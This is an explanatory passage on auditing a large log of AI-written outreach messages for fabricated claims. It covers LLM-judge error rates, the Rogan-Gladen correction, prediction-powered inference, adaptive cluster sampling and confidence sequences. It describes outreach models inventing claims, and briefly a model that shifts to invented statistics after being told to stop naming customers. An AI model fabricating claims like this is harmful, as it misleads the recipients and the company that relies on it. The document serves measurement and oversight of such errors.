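A language-model judge could read all five million messages. That would remove the sampling error but leave the judge's mistakes, which don't average out however many messages it reads. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, give an example from Japanese television news, where people and face-recognition software labelled the same 67,062 frames. The software missed 18% of the sitting prime minister's appearances. An estimate based on its labels for every frame put the prime minister's screen time about a sixth too low.

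### What a flag is worth

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of messages with a fabrication that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of messages without one that it flags. Suppose the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With a fabrication | 17,573 | 925 | 18,498 |
| Without | 49,815 | 4,931,687 | 4,981,502 |
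| **Total** | **67,388** | **4,932,612** | **5,000,000** |

The judge flags 95% of the messages that contain a fabrication and 1% of the clean ones. Because there are 269 clean messages for every one with a fabrication, only 26% of the roughly 67,400 messages it flags contain a fabrication.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The judge classifies 99.0% of messages correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 99.6% correctly.

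Reading every flagged message would take people about 1,100 hours at a minute each. They would find the 17,573 fabrications that the judge caught but learn nothing about the 925 it missed. To estimate how many it missed, they have to sample the unflagged messages. If they read 1,000 of those at random and found no fabrications, the 95% upper bound on the number missed would still be about 14,800.

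### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the true rate. Let θ be the fabrication rate, s the sensitivity, α the false-positive rate and q the share of messages that the judge flags. Flags come from both kinds of message, so

q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. In the example, q is 1.348%, so the estimate is 0.348% divided by 0.94, or 0.37%, which matches the true rate.

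In practice, the auditor has to estimate s and α from messages that people have also read. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and α are close together. Here they are 94 percentage points apart, but the correction is still unstable because the true rate is below the false-positive rate. Most flags are false, so the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers. An error of 0.1 percentage points in α changes the estimate by about 5,300 messages.

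Suppose the auditor estimates α from 1,000 clean messages. The judge flags ten of them on average, but if it flags 14 or more, the estimated α exceeds q and the estimated fabrication rate is negative. This happens in about 13% of audits. If the company had already repaired the bad template, lowering the true fabrication rate to 0.01%, the estimate would be negative in about 42% of audits.

Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction on recommendations of items that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. If an auditor does the same, a zero means only that the judge flagged no more messages than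 its false-positive rate would explain.

The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught about a fifth of known kinds of defect. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the corrected estimate was zero or less, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

Errors in the sensitivity change the estimate less. If the auditor used 85% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise from 18,498 to about 20,700. But sensitivity is much harder to measure, because only messages with a fabrication provide information about it. According to tables by Anglin, one standard method requires about 93 such messages to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within five points. If 0.37% of messages contain a fabrication, an auditor would have to read about 25,000 random messages to find that many.

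The final interval has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how large that uncertainty can be. An automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. People read a random sample of the messages, and the auditor computes

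estimated rate = share flagged in the whole log + average of (human label − judge label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for a fabrication and 0 otherwise. Suppose people find 4 fabrications in 1,000 random messages, and the judge flagged 14 of the same messages. The average difference is −10/1,000, or −1%. Adding this to the judge's 1.348% gives 0.348%, or about 17,400 messages.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumptions about how the predicting model works. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is very inaccurate, because the random sample estimates the judge's average error on this log.

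A poor judge does make the estimate less precise, though, and so does a fairly good judge when fabrications are rare. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for several estimators. With 1,000 human readings and a judge that has labelled the whole log, the example gives:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | In messages |
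|---|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample, no judge | 0.19 | 9,600 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.34 | 16,900 |
| PPI | 0.32 | 15,900 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.17 | 8,300 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged messages | 0.06 | 3,100 |

Both Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI are worse than ignoring the judge. They use the random sample to estimate how often the judge and the readers disagree, which is about 1% of the time, instead of estimating the 0.37% fabrication rate directly. When both rates are low, plain PPI helps only if the judge's error rate is lower than the fabrication rate.

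*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by multiplying every judge label by a weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight in the example is 0.26, about the chance that a flag is right. With that weight, 1,000 readings give about as precise an estimate as 1,300 would without a judge. This is a modest gain for five million automated readings, and it assumes the auditor knows the best weight. A real auditor would have to estimate the weight from a sample with about four fabrications.

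Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels no standard estimator beats the best-weighted version of PPI in large samples, and that Rogan-Gladen is less precise than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human preferences between chatbot answers, using a tenth of the human labels for the correction. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with weighted PPI and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. Their simulations used true rates of 10% to 90%, far above those in outreach.

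The last row of the table uses the judge's labels as strata, with 305 readings of flagged messages and 695 of unflagged ones. This design does much better because people read many more flagged messages than the 13 or so in a random sample of 1,000. PPI can't improve the estimate further, because all messages in a stratum have the same judge label. Liu and colleagues found something similar with numerical scores. After they divided the items into ten score strata, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

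### Separate corrections for separate strata

A single weight is a poor compromise if the judge is reliable for some messages and not for others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, therefore apply the correction within each stratum, a method they call *StratPPI*. If w_k is stratum k's share of the log and λ_k is its weight,

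estimated rate = Σ w_k × [ λ_k × share flagged in k + average of (human label − λ_k × judge label) in k ]

Suppose all 49,815 false positives are in the 2,000 small templates, perhaps because those templates mention new customers who aren't on the judge's list. The best weight is then close to 0 in this stratum, where nearly every flag is false, and close to 1 in the other four million messages, where every flag is right. With 200 readings from the small templates and 800 from the rest, the standard error is about 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for a single weight.

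Stratifying by template size without the judge would leave the standard error at 0.19, so the gain comes from using the judge only where it is reliable. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, StratPPI is at least as precise as weighted PPI when estimating an average. But an outreach stratum may contain very few fabrications, which would make both its weight and its standard error doubtful.

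### What the methods assume

| Method | What has to be true | How it could fail in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge has the same two error rates on this log as on the messages used to measure them | A new template contains a claim that the judge misreads |
| PPI | People read a random sample of this log | People read only flagged messages, or the easiest ones |
| StratPPI | People read a random sample of every stratum, and the auditor knows the stratum sizes | Some strata have too few readings |

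One practical advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that a company can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing them requires the judge to behave the same way on the output of different models. PPI needs new human readings for every audit, but those readings protect the auditor if the judge's behaviour changes.

All three methods treat the human label as correct. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed human labellers the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls their answers towards it. This would make the judge look more accurate than it is, so an auditor should hide the verdict until the labeller has decided.

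### An experiment with exam questions

Choi and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether using an automated judge saves human work. Eight models answered exam questions and judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels a Rogan-Gladen correction would need and compared that with the number needed when people check a simple random sample of answers directly.

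The correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, the test that included images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, which needed about 31% fewer labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but the correction needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones.

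Adding the cost of running the judge makes the result worse. The judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 among the six successful pairs. A reader who earns $30 an hour and takes a minute per item costs $0.50 per label, so the judge would save money in only two of the six pairs. Even this calculation favors the judge, because it leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge's errors.

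These results are evidence against the Rogan-Gladen correction more than against automated judges. In large samples, weighted PPI requires no more human labels than direct checking, because setting the judge's weight to zero makes the two methods the same.

The exam answers also had far higher error rates than the outreach in the example, where the fabrication rate is 0.37%. GPT-5.5 got 19% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and the models got between 36% and 73% of the MMMU-Pro questions wrong. With the judge from the example, the formula in Choi and colleagues gives a ratio of 0.33, so the correction would need about three times as many human labels as direct checking. The judge's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.3% for the two methods to need the same number.

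### When the judge's mistakes follow templates

The Rogan-Gladen calculations treat 95% and 1% as fixed properties of the judge. But if a judge wrongly accepts "most dentists in your city already use us", it will probably accept the sentence in every message that contains it. It could then miss all 18,000 fabrications in the bad template. With the assumed error rates, Rogan-Gladen would then estimate about 300 fabrications instead of 18,498.

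A high measured sensitivity wouldn't rule this out. If the auditor measured it on 300 fabrications from last quarter's bad template, the figure would describe the judge's response to only one false claim. PPI is safer because a random sample of the current log would contain about four fabrications the judge had missed, and the correction would, on average, add the missed fabrications back into the estimate.

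Judging each message several times doesn't solve the problem of the judge's mistakes. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge 250 exam-style answers ten times each under three prompts. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For one of the most consistent judges, doubling the number of verdicts to 20 would have raised the equivalent number of independent verdicts from 1.116 to 1.123.

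This consistency can distort estimates of a judge's error rates that are based on repeated verdicts alone. The usual statistical model assumes that the verdicts on an item are independent given its true label, so ten identical wrong verdicts count as evidence of accuracy. In 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, the model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate that people had measured.

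Zhang and Martinez instead use a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution. The model's intervals contained the measured rate in about 90% of cases on the balanced set. The experiment repeated judgments of a single item, so the model applies to different messages from one template only by analogy. The correlation between verdicts on such messages is probably high when the false sentence is fixed text and lower when a model rewrites it for each recipient. At a correlation of 0.8, even 20,000 verdicts on one template would give no more information than 1.25 independent ones.

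The human readings used to check the judge therefore have to cover many templates. In the television study by Broska and Howes, the software's errors had a correlation of 0.50 within a broadcast. When people labelled 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the estimate's error compared with spreading the same number of labels over all broadcasts.

Ordinary weighted PPI intervals, which treat frames as independent, contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that accounted for clustering contained it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting. But the simulation drew a new set of broadcasts each time, so it corresponds to an audit that samples templates first or forecasts results for future templates. A simple random sample of messages from the complete log doesn't need the clustering adjustment.

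Flags also help find bad templates. If the judge's errors are spread evenly, it flags about 86% of the messages from the bad template and about 1% of those from any other, so counting flags by template would expose the bad one. A person should still read a few messages from any heavily flagged template, because the judge may be wrongly flagging a true sentence that they all share. A person should also read at least one message from each template with few flags, because a bad template that the judge wrongly accepts has as few flags as a sound one.

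## Following up a fabrication without spoiling the estimate

An auditor who finds a fabrication will want to read more messages from the same template. Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 messages contains four fabrications, all from one template. The auditor reads 30 more messages from that template and finds fabrications in 27 of them.

The extra readings help with the repair. They put the template's own fabrication rate at 90%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 98%, so the fault affects most of its messages. Comparing the 27 false messages with the three clean ones may also reveal the cause, such as a field that is blank only in the false ones.

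But pooling these 30 messages with the first 1,000 ruins the estimate for the whole log. The pooled sample has 31 fabrications in 1,030 messages, or 3.0%, which implies about 150,000 fabrications in the log's five million messages. The true rate is 0.37%, and the first 1,000 messages alone gave 0.4%. The pooled rate is too high because the bad template accounts for 0.4% of the log but about 3.3% of the pooled sample.

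### Separate samples for detection and estimation

The simplest remedy is to record why each message was read and to estimate the rate only from messages drawn at random. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide from a US government laboratory, says that the usual average over all readings is biased after any follow-up, while the average over the initial sample is not. Follow-up readings go into a separate detection sample, along with complaints and messages that a judge flagged. The auditor can choose messages for this sample in any way, because it is used only to find faults.

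An estimate of a template's own rate should also exclude the first fabrication found, because the auditor picked the template only after finding it. Suppose a template of 200,000 messages contains 20 fabrications, the random sample happens to include one of them, and 30 further readings from the template are clean. Counting all 31 readings gives a rate of 3.2%, or about 6,500 fabrications.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, apply the same separation to the confidence scores of language models. They use one set of prompts to repair the scores, another to decide whether to adopt the repair, and a third to look for remaining errors. They keep all the answers to a prompt in the same set because those answers often share mistakes. An auditor who tests whether a new instruction stops fabrication in future templates should likewise keep all the messages from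 a template in the same set. An instruction adjusted using some of a template's messages would probably look better than it is when tested on the others.

### Adaptive cluster sampling

An auditor can also use the follow-up readings in the estimate, with a correction for how they were chosen. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989 preprint, published 1990) develops a method for rare, clustered populations, such as endangered birds. Observers visit randomly chosen sites, and whenever they find a bird, they also search the neighbouring sites. They repeat this around each new site where they find birds, until they find no more.

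In outreach, a message's neighbours can be all the other messages from its template, so finding one fabrication leads the auditor to read every message from that template. The fabricated messages in a template form what Thompson calls a *network*, because drawing any one of them leads to all the others. The template's clean messages are *edge units*. The auditor reads them during the follow-up, but drawing one in the initial sample wouldn't lead to any further reading.

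The estimator divides the size of each network found by the chance that the initial sample would hit it:

estimated total = Σ m_k / α_k, with α_k = 1 − C(N − m_k, n) / C(N, n)

Here m_k is the number of fabrications in network k, N is the number of messages in the log, and n is the initial sample size. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with networks in place of single messages.

Suppose a log of 100 messages contains four fabrications, all from one template of five messages, and the auditor draws ten messages at random. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes with the same title as Thompson's paper, gives 0.348 as the chance of drawing at least one member of a network of four in this setting. If the sample includes a fabrication, the auditor reads the rest of the template and estimates 4/0.348, or 11.5 fabrications. Otherwise the estimate is zero. Over repeated samples,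 the average estimate is 0.348 × 11.5, or 4, which is the correct total.

The follow-up lowers the standard deviation from 5.9 to 5.5. It also adds 1.3 readings on average, and a simple random sample with that many extra readings would have almost the same standard deviation.

Thompson's examples show much larger gains, but mostly for counts. When nine of 400 squares contained objects, with up to 86 in a single square, the method was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as a simple random sample of the same expected size. In another example, Thompson recorded only whether each square contained any objects, which is closer to an outreach audit. With an initial sample of ten squares, the method's variance was 72% higher than that of a simple random sample. The two methods had equal variance at 50 squares, and at 200 the method's variance was about a tenth as large.

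The method needs an initial sample large enough to contain several fabrications from the same network. If the initial sample contains c fabrications from a network on average, following up multiplies the variance due to that network by about c/(e^c − 1). This factor is 0.95 when c is 0.1, 0.58 when c is 1, and 0.03 when c is 5.

Zhang (2020), in *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation*, found the same reductions in a simulation of 100,000 people with 1,000 infections in networks of 100. Contact tracing expanded an initial sample of 1,000 people to 1,631, but a simple random sample of 1,630 was just as precise, with a standard deviation of 24% of the true total. An initial sample of 5,000 grew to 5,944 and had a standard deviation of 2%, compared with 14% for a simple random sample of 5,000.

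In the invented log, an initial sample of 1,000 messages contains an average of 3.6 fabrications from the bad template. Adaptive cluster sampling lowers the standard deviation of the estimated total from 9,600 to about 3,400. However, the auditor then usually has to read all 20,000 messages from the bad template and occasionally all 200,000 from a large one, an average of about 29,000 in total. A simple random sample of about 8,000 messages would be as precise.

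The calculation changes if follow-up takes little work. If the fabrication is a fixed sentence, software can search every message for it in seconds, and the auditor gets the smaller standard deviation with little more work than the original 1,000 readings.

If the wording varies, 30 random follow-up readings can replace a full count. If 27 of the 30 readings in the bad template find fabrications, the auditor estimates that it has 20,000 × 27/30 = 18,000 fabrications. Dividing by the 97.3% chance that the initial sample includes at least one of them gives about 18,500. If the follow-up readings in a template find no fabrications, its estimate is 5,000, the number of messages that each initial reading represents. This estimator is only approximately unbiased, but its standard deviation is about 3,600. About one audit in 37 still misses the bad template entirely.

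### The cleaned remainder

Suppose the company removes the bad template after the audit. A manager points out that the other 996 messages in the sample were clean, and concludes from the rule of three that at most 0.3% of the remaining messages contain a fabrication.

But removing every template found to contain a fabrication guarantees that the rest of the sample is clean. The rule then doesn't apply, because it assumes that any fabrication in the sample would have raised the bound.

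In the invented log, the manager's conclusion happens to be true, since only 498 fabrications remain. It would be badly wrong in the earlier case of 2,000 false small templates, where about 900,000 false messages would remain.

If an audit has caught many templates exactly once, there are probably many others it hasn't caught yet. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply similar reasoning to software defects in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. For a company about to release software after a trial, they estimate the chance that the next user will meet an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the number of reports.

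A sample of 1,000 from the log with 2,000 false templates would include about 181 of those templates exactly once. The estimate is therefore 18%, or about 900,000 messages, which is correct. *STADS* (2018) uses the same estimator for automated software testing and traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes.

The estimate is at least as high as the true value on average, but it isn't a 95% bound, despite the paper's title. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached the true value 53% of the time. In the audit with four fabrications from one template, no template was caught exactly once, so the estimate is zero.

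To get a guaranteed upper bound on the fabrications that remain, the auditor can draw a fresh random sample from the remaining 4,980,000 messages. If the auditor reads 1,000 of them and finds no fabrications, the bound is about 14,900. The first sample can also give a valid bound if the auditor calculates it before removing any messages. In that sample, four fabrications in 1,000 readings gave a bound of 45,700 for the whole log. If the auditor has counted all 18,000 fabrications in the bad template, subtracting them leaves at most 27,700 elsewhere.

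### Checking the bound every week

A company that monitors its outreach may recalculate the bound every week and stop when the result looks good. Suppose the auditor reads 100 random messages a week from the invented log, adds them to the earlier readings and computes a new Clopper-Pearson bound. In any given week, the chance that the bound is below the true rate is at most 5%, but the chance that this happens at least once in 52 weeks is about 15%. An auditor who waits for a favourable week is therefore more likely to report a bound that is too low.

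Checking results more often causes more false positives. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good language models. With 200 checks at a nominal error rate of 5%, standard methods wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. With one planned check, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check it at any time and stop for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, illustrate this with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. The intervals for the two colours stop overlapping after 61 draws, so an observer can stop there and say with 95% confidence that most balls are green. If the draws continue, the intervals shrink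 to the exact numbers by the time the urn is empty.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops one way to construct such a sequence, using imaginary bets. For each possible fabrication rate θ, a gambler starts with €1 and, before each message is checked, bets half of their current money that it will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the rate were θ. A fabrication halves the money, and a clean message multiplies it by 1 + θ/(2(1 − θ)). If θ is the true rate, the gambler's chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor therefore rules out every θ for which the gambler has reached €20.

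Betting everything would give the ordinary bound of 0.30% after 1,000 clean readings, but the gambler would lose everything at the first fabrication. Betting half avoids this at the cost of a higher bound:

| Fabrications in 1,000 readings | Clopper-Pearson, one planned check | Half-stake bets, checks at any time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 0.91% | 1.15% |
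| 10 | 1.69% | 1.98% |

When the auditor finds no fabrications, the bound that allows repeated checks is twice as high as the ordinary bound, so it takes about twice as many clean readings to reach a given target. The stake doesn't have to be half, but the auditor has to choose it before seeing the messages it applies to. An auditor who plans to look only once should use the ordinary bound.

Researchers now apply confidence sequences to language models. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 audits of 3,000 tasks each, in which people check a random share of an agent's results, and recalculated the interval after every task. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, but was wider on average at the end. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood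 Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the labels collected so far to decide which items people should check next. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) tracks how well a model's predictions match its environment while it runs.

### When the prompt changes

A confidence sequence allows for repeated checks, but not for a change in what the auditor is measuring. The guarantee in Ameur and colleagues requires a stable success rate, and they say it doesn't cover updates to the agent. For outreach, a changed prompt starts a new population. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) lists changed prompt templates, updated model weights and changes in the data as reasons a system's output shifts. A new contact list with more blank fields could matter as much as a new instruction.

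Suppose 30 weeks of monitoring have produced 3,000 clean readings, and then a new prompt makes the model invent something in 2% of messages. The next 100 readings contain two fabrications on average. Pooling them with the old readings gives a rate of 0.06% and an ordinary upper bound of 0.20%, which is a tenth of the true rate. The 100 new readings alone give an estimate of 2% and a bound of 6.2%, which is imprecise but describes the messages the company is now sending.

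After an edit to one template, only that template's old readings stop applying to new messages, but changing the model or an instruction that all templates share makes every template's old readings out of date. The old readings still describe the messages sent before the change. Repairing the bad template doesn't remove its 18,000 fabrications from the log, so the rate for messages already sent remains 0.37%.

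A company that changes its prompts often may struggle to collect enough readings for each version. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes an alarm that keeps running through changes to a question-answering service. The alarm tests whether every version has kept its miss rate within a set limit, and the operator must fix the version, the limit and the bet before each question arrives. An outreach company could use a similar alarm to test the claim that no version's fabrication rate exceeds, say, 0.1%, but it wouldn't estimate the current version's rate.

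A repaired template also needs a fresh sample because the repair may expose another fault. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a software bug to a closed door, because users can't reach the defects behind it until the bug is fixed. Similarly, a model told to stop naming customers may start inventing statistics to make the same point. Searching the new messages for the old false names would miss these, so someone has to read a random sample of the messages in full. Ruling out a fabrication rate of 3% takes about 100 messages with no fabrications.
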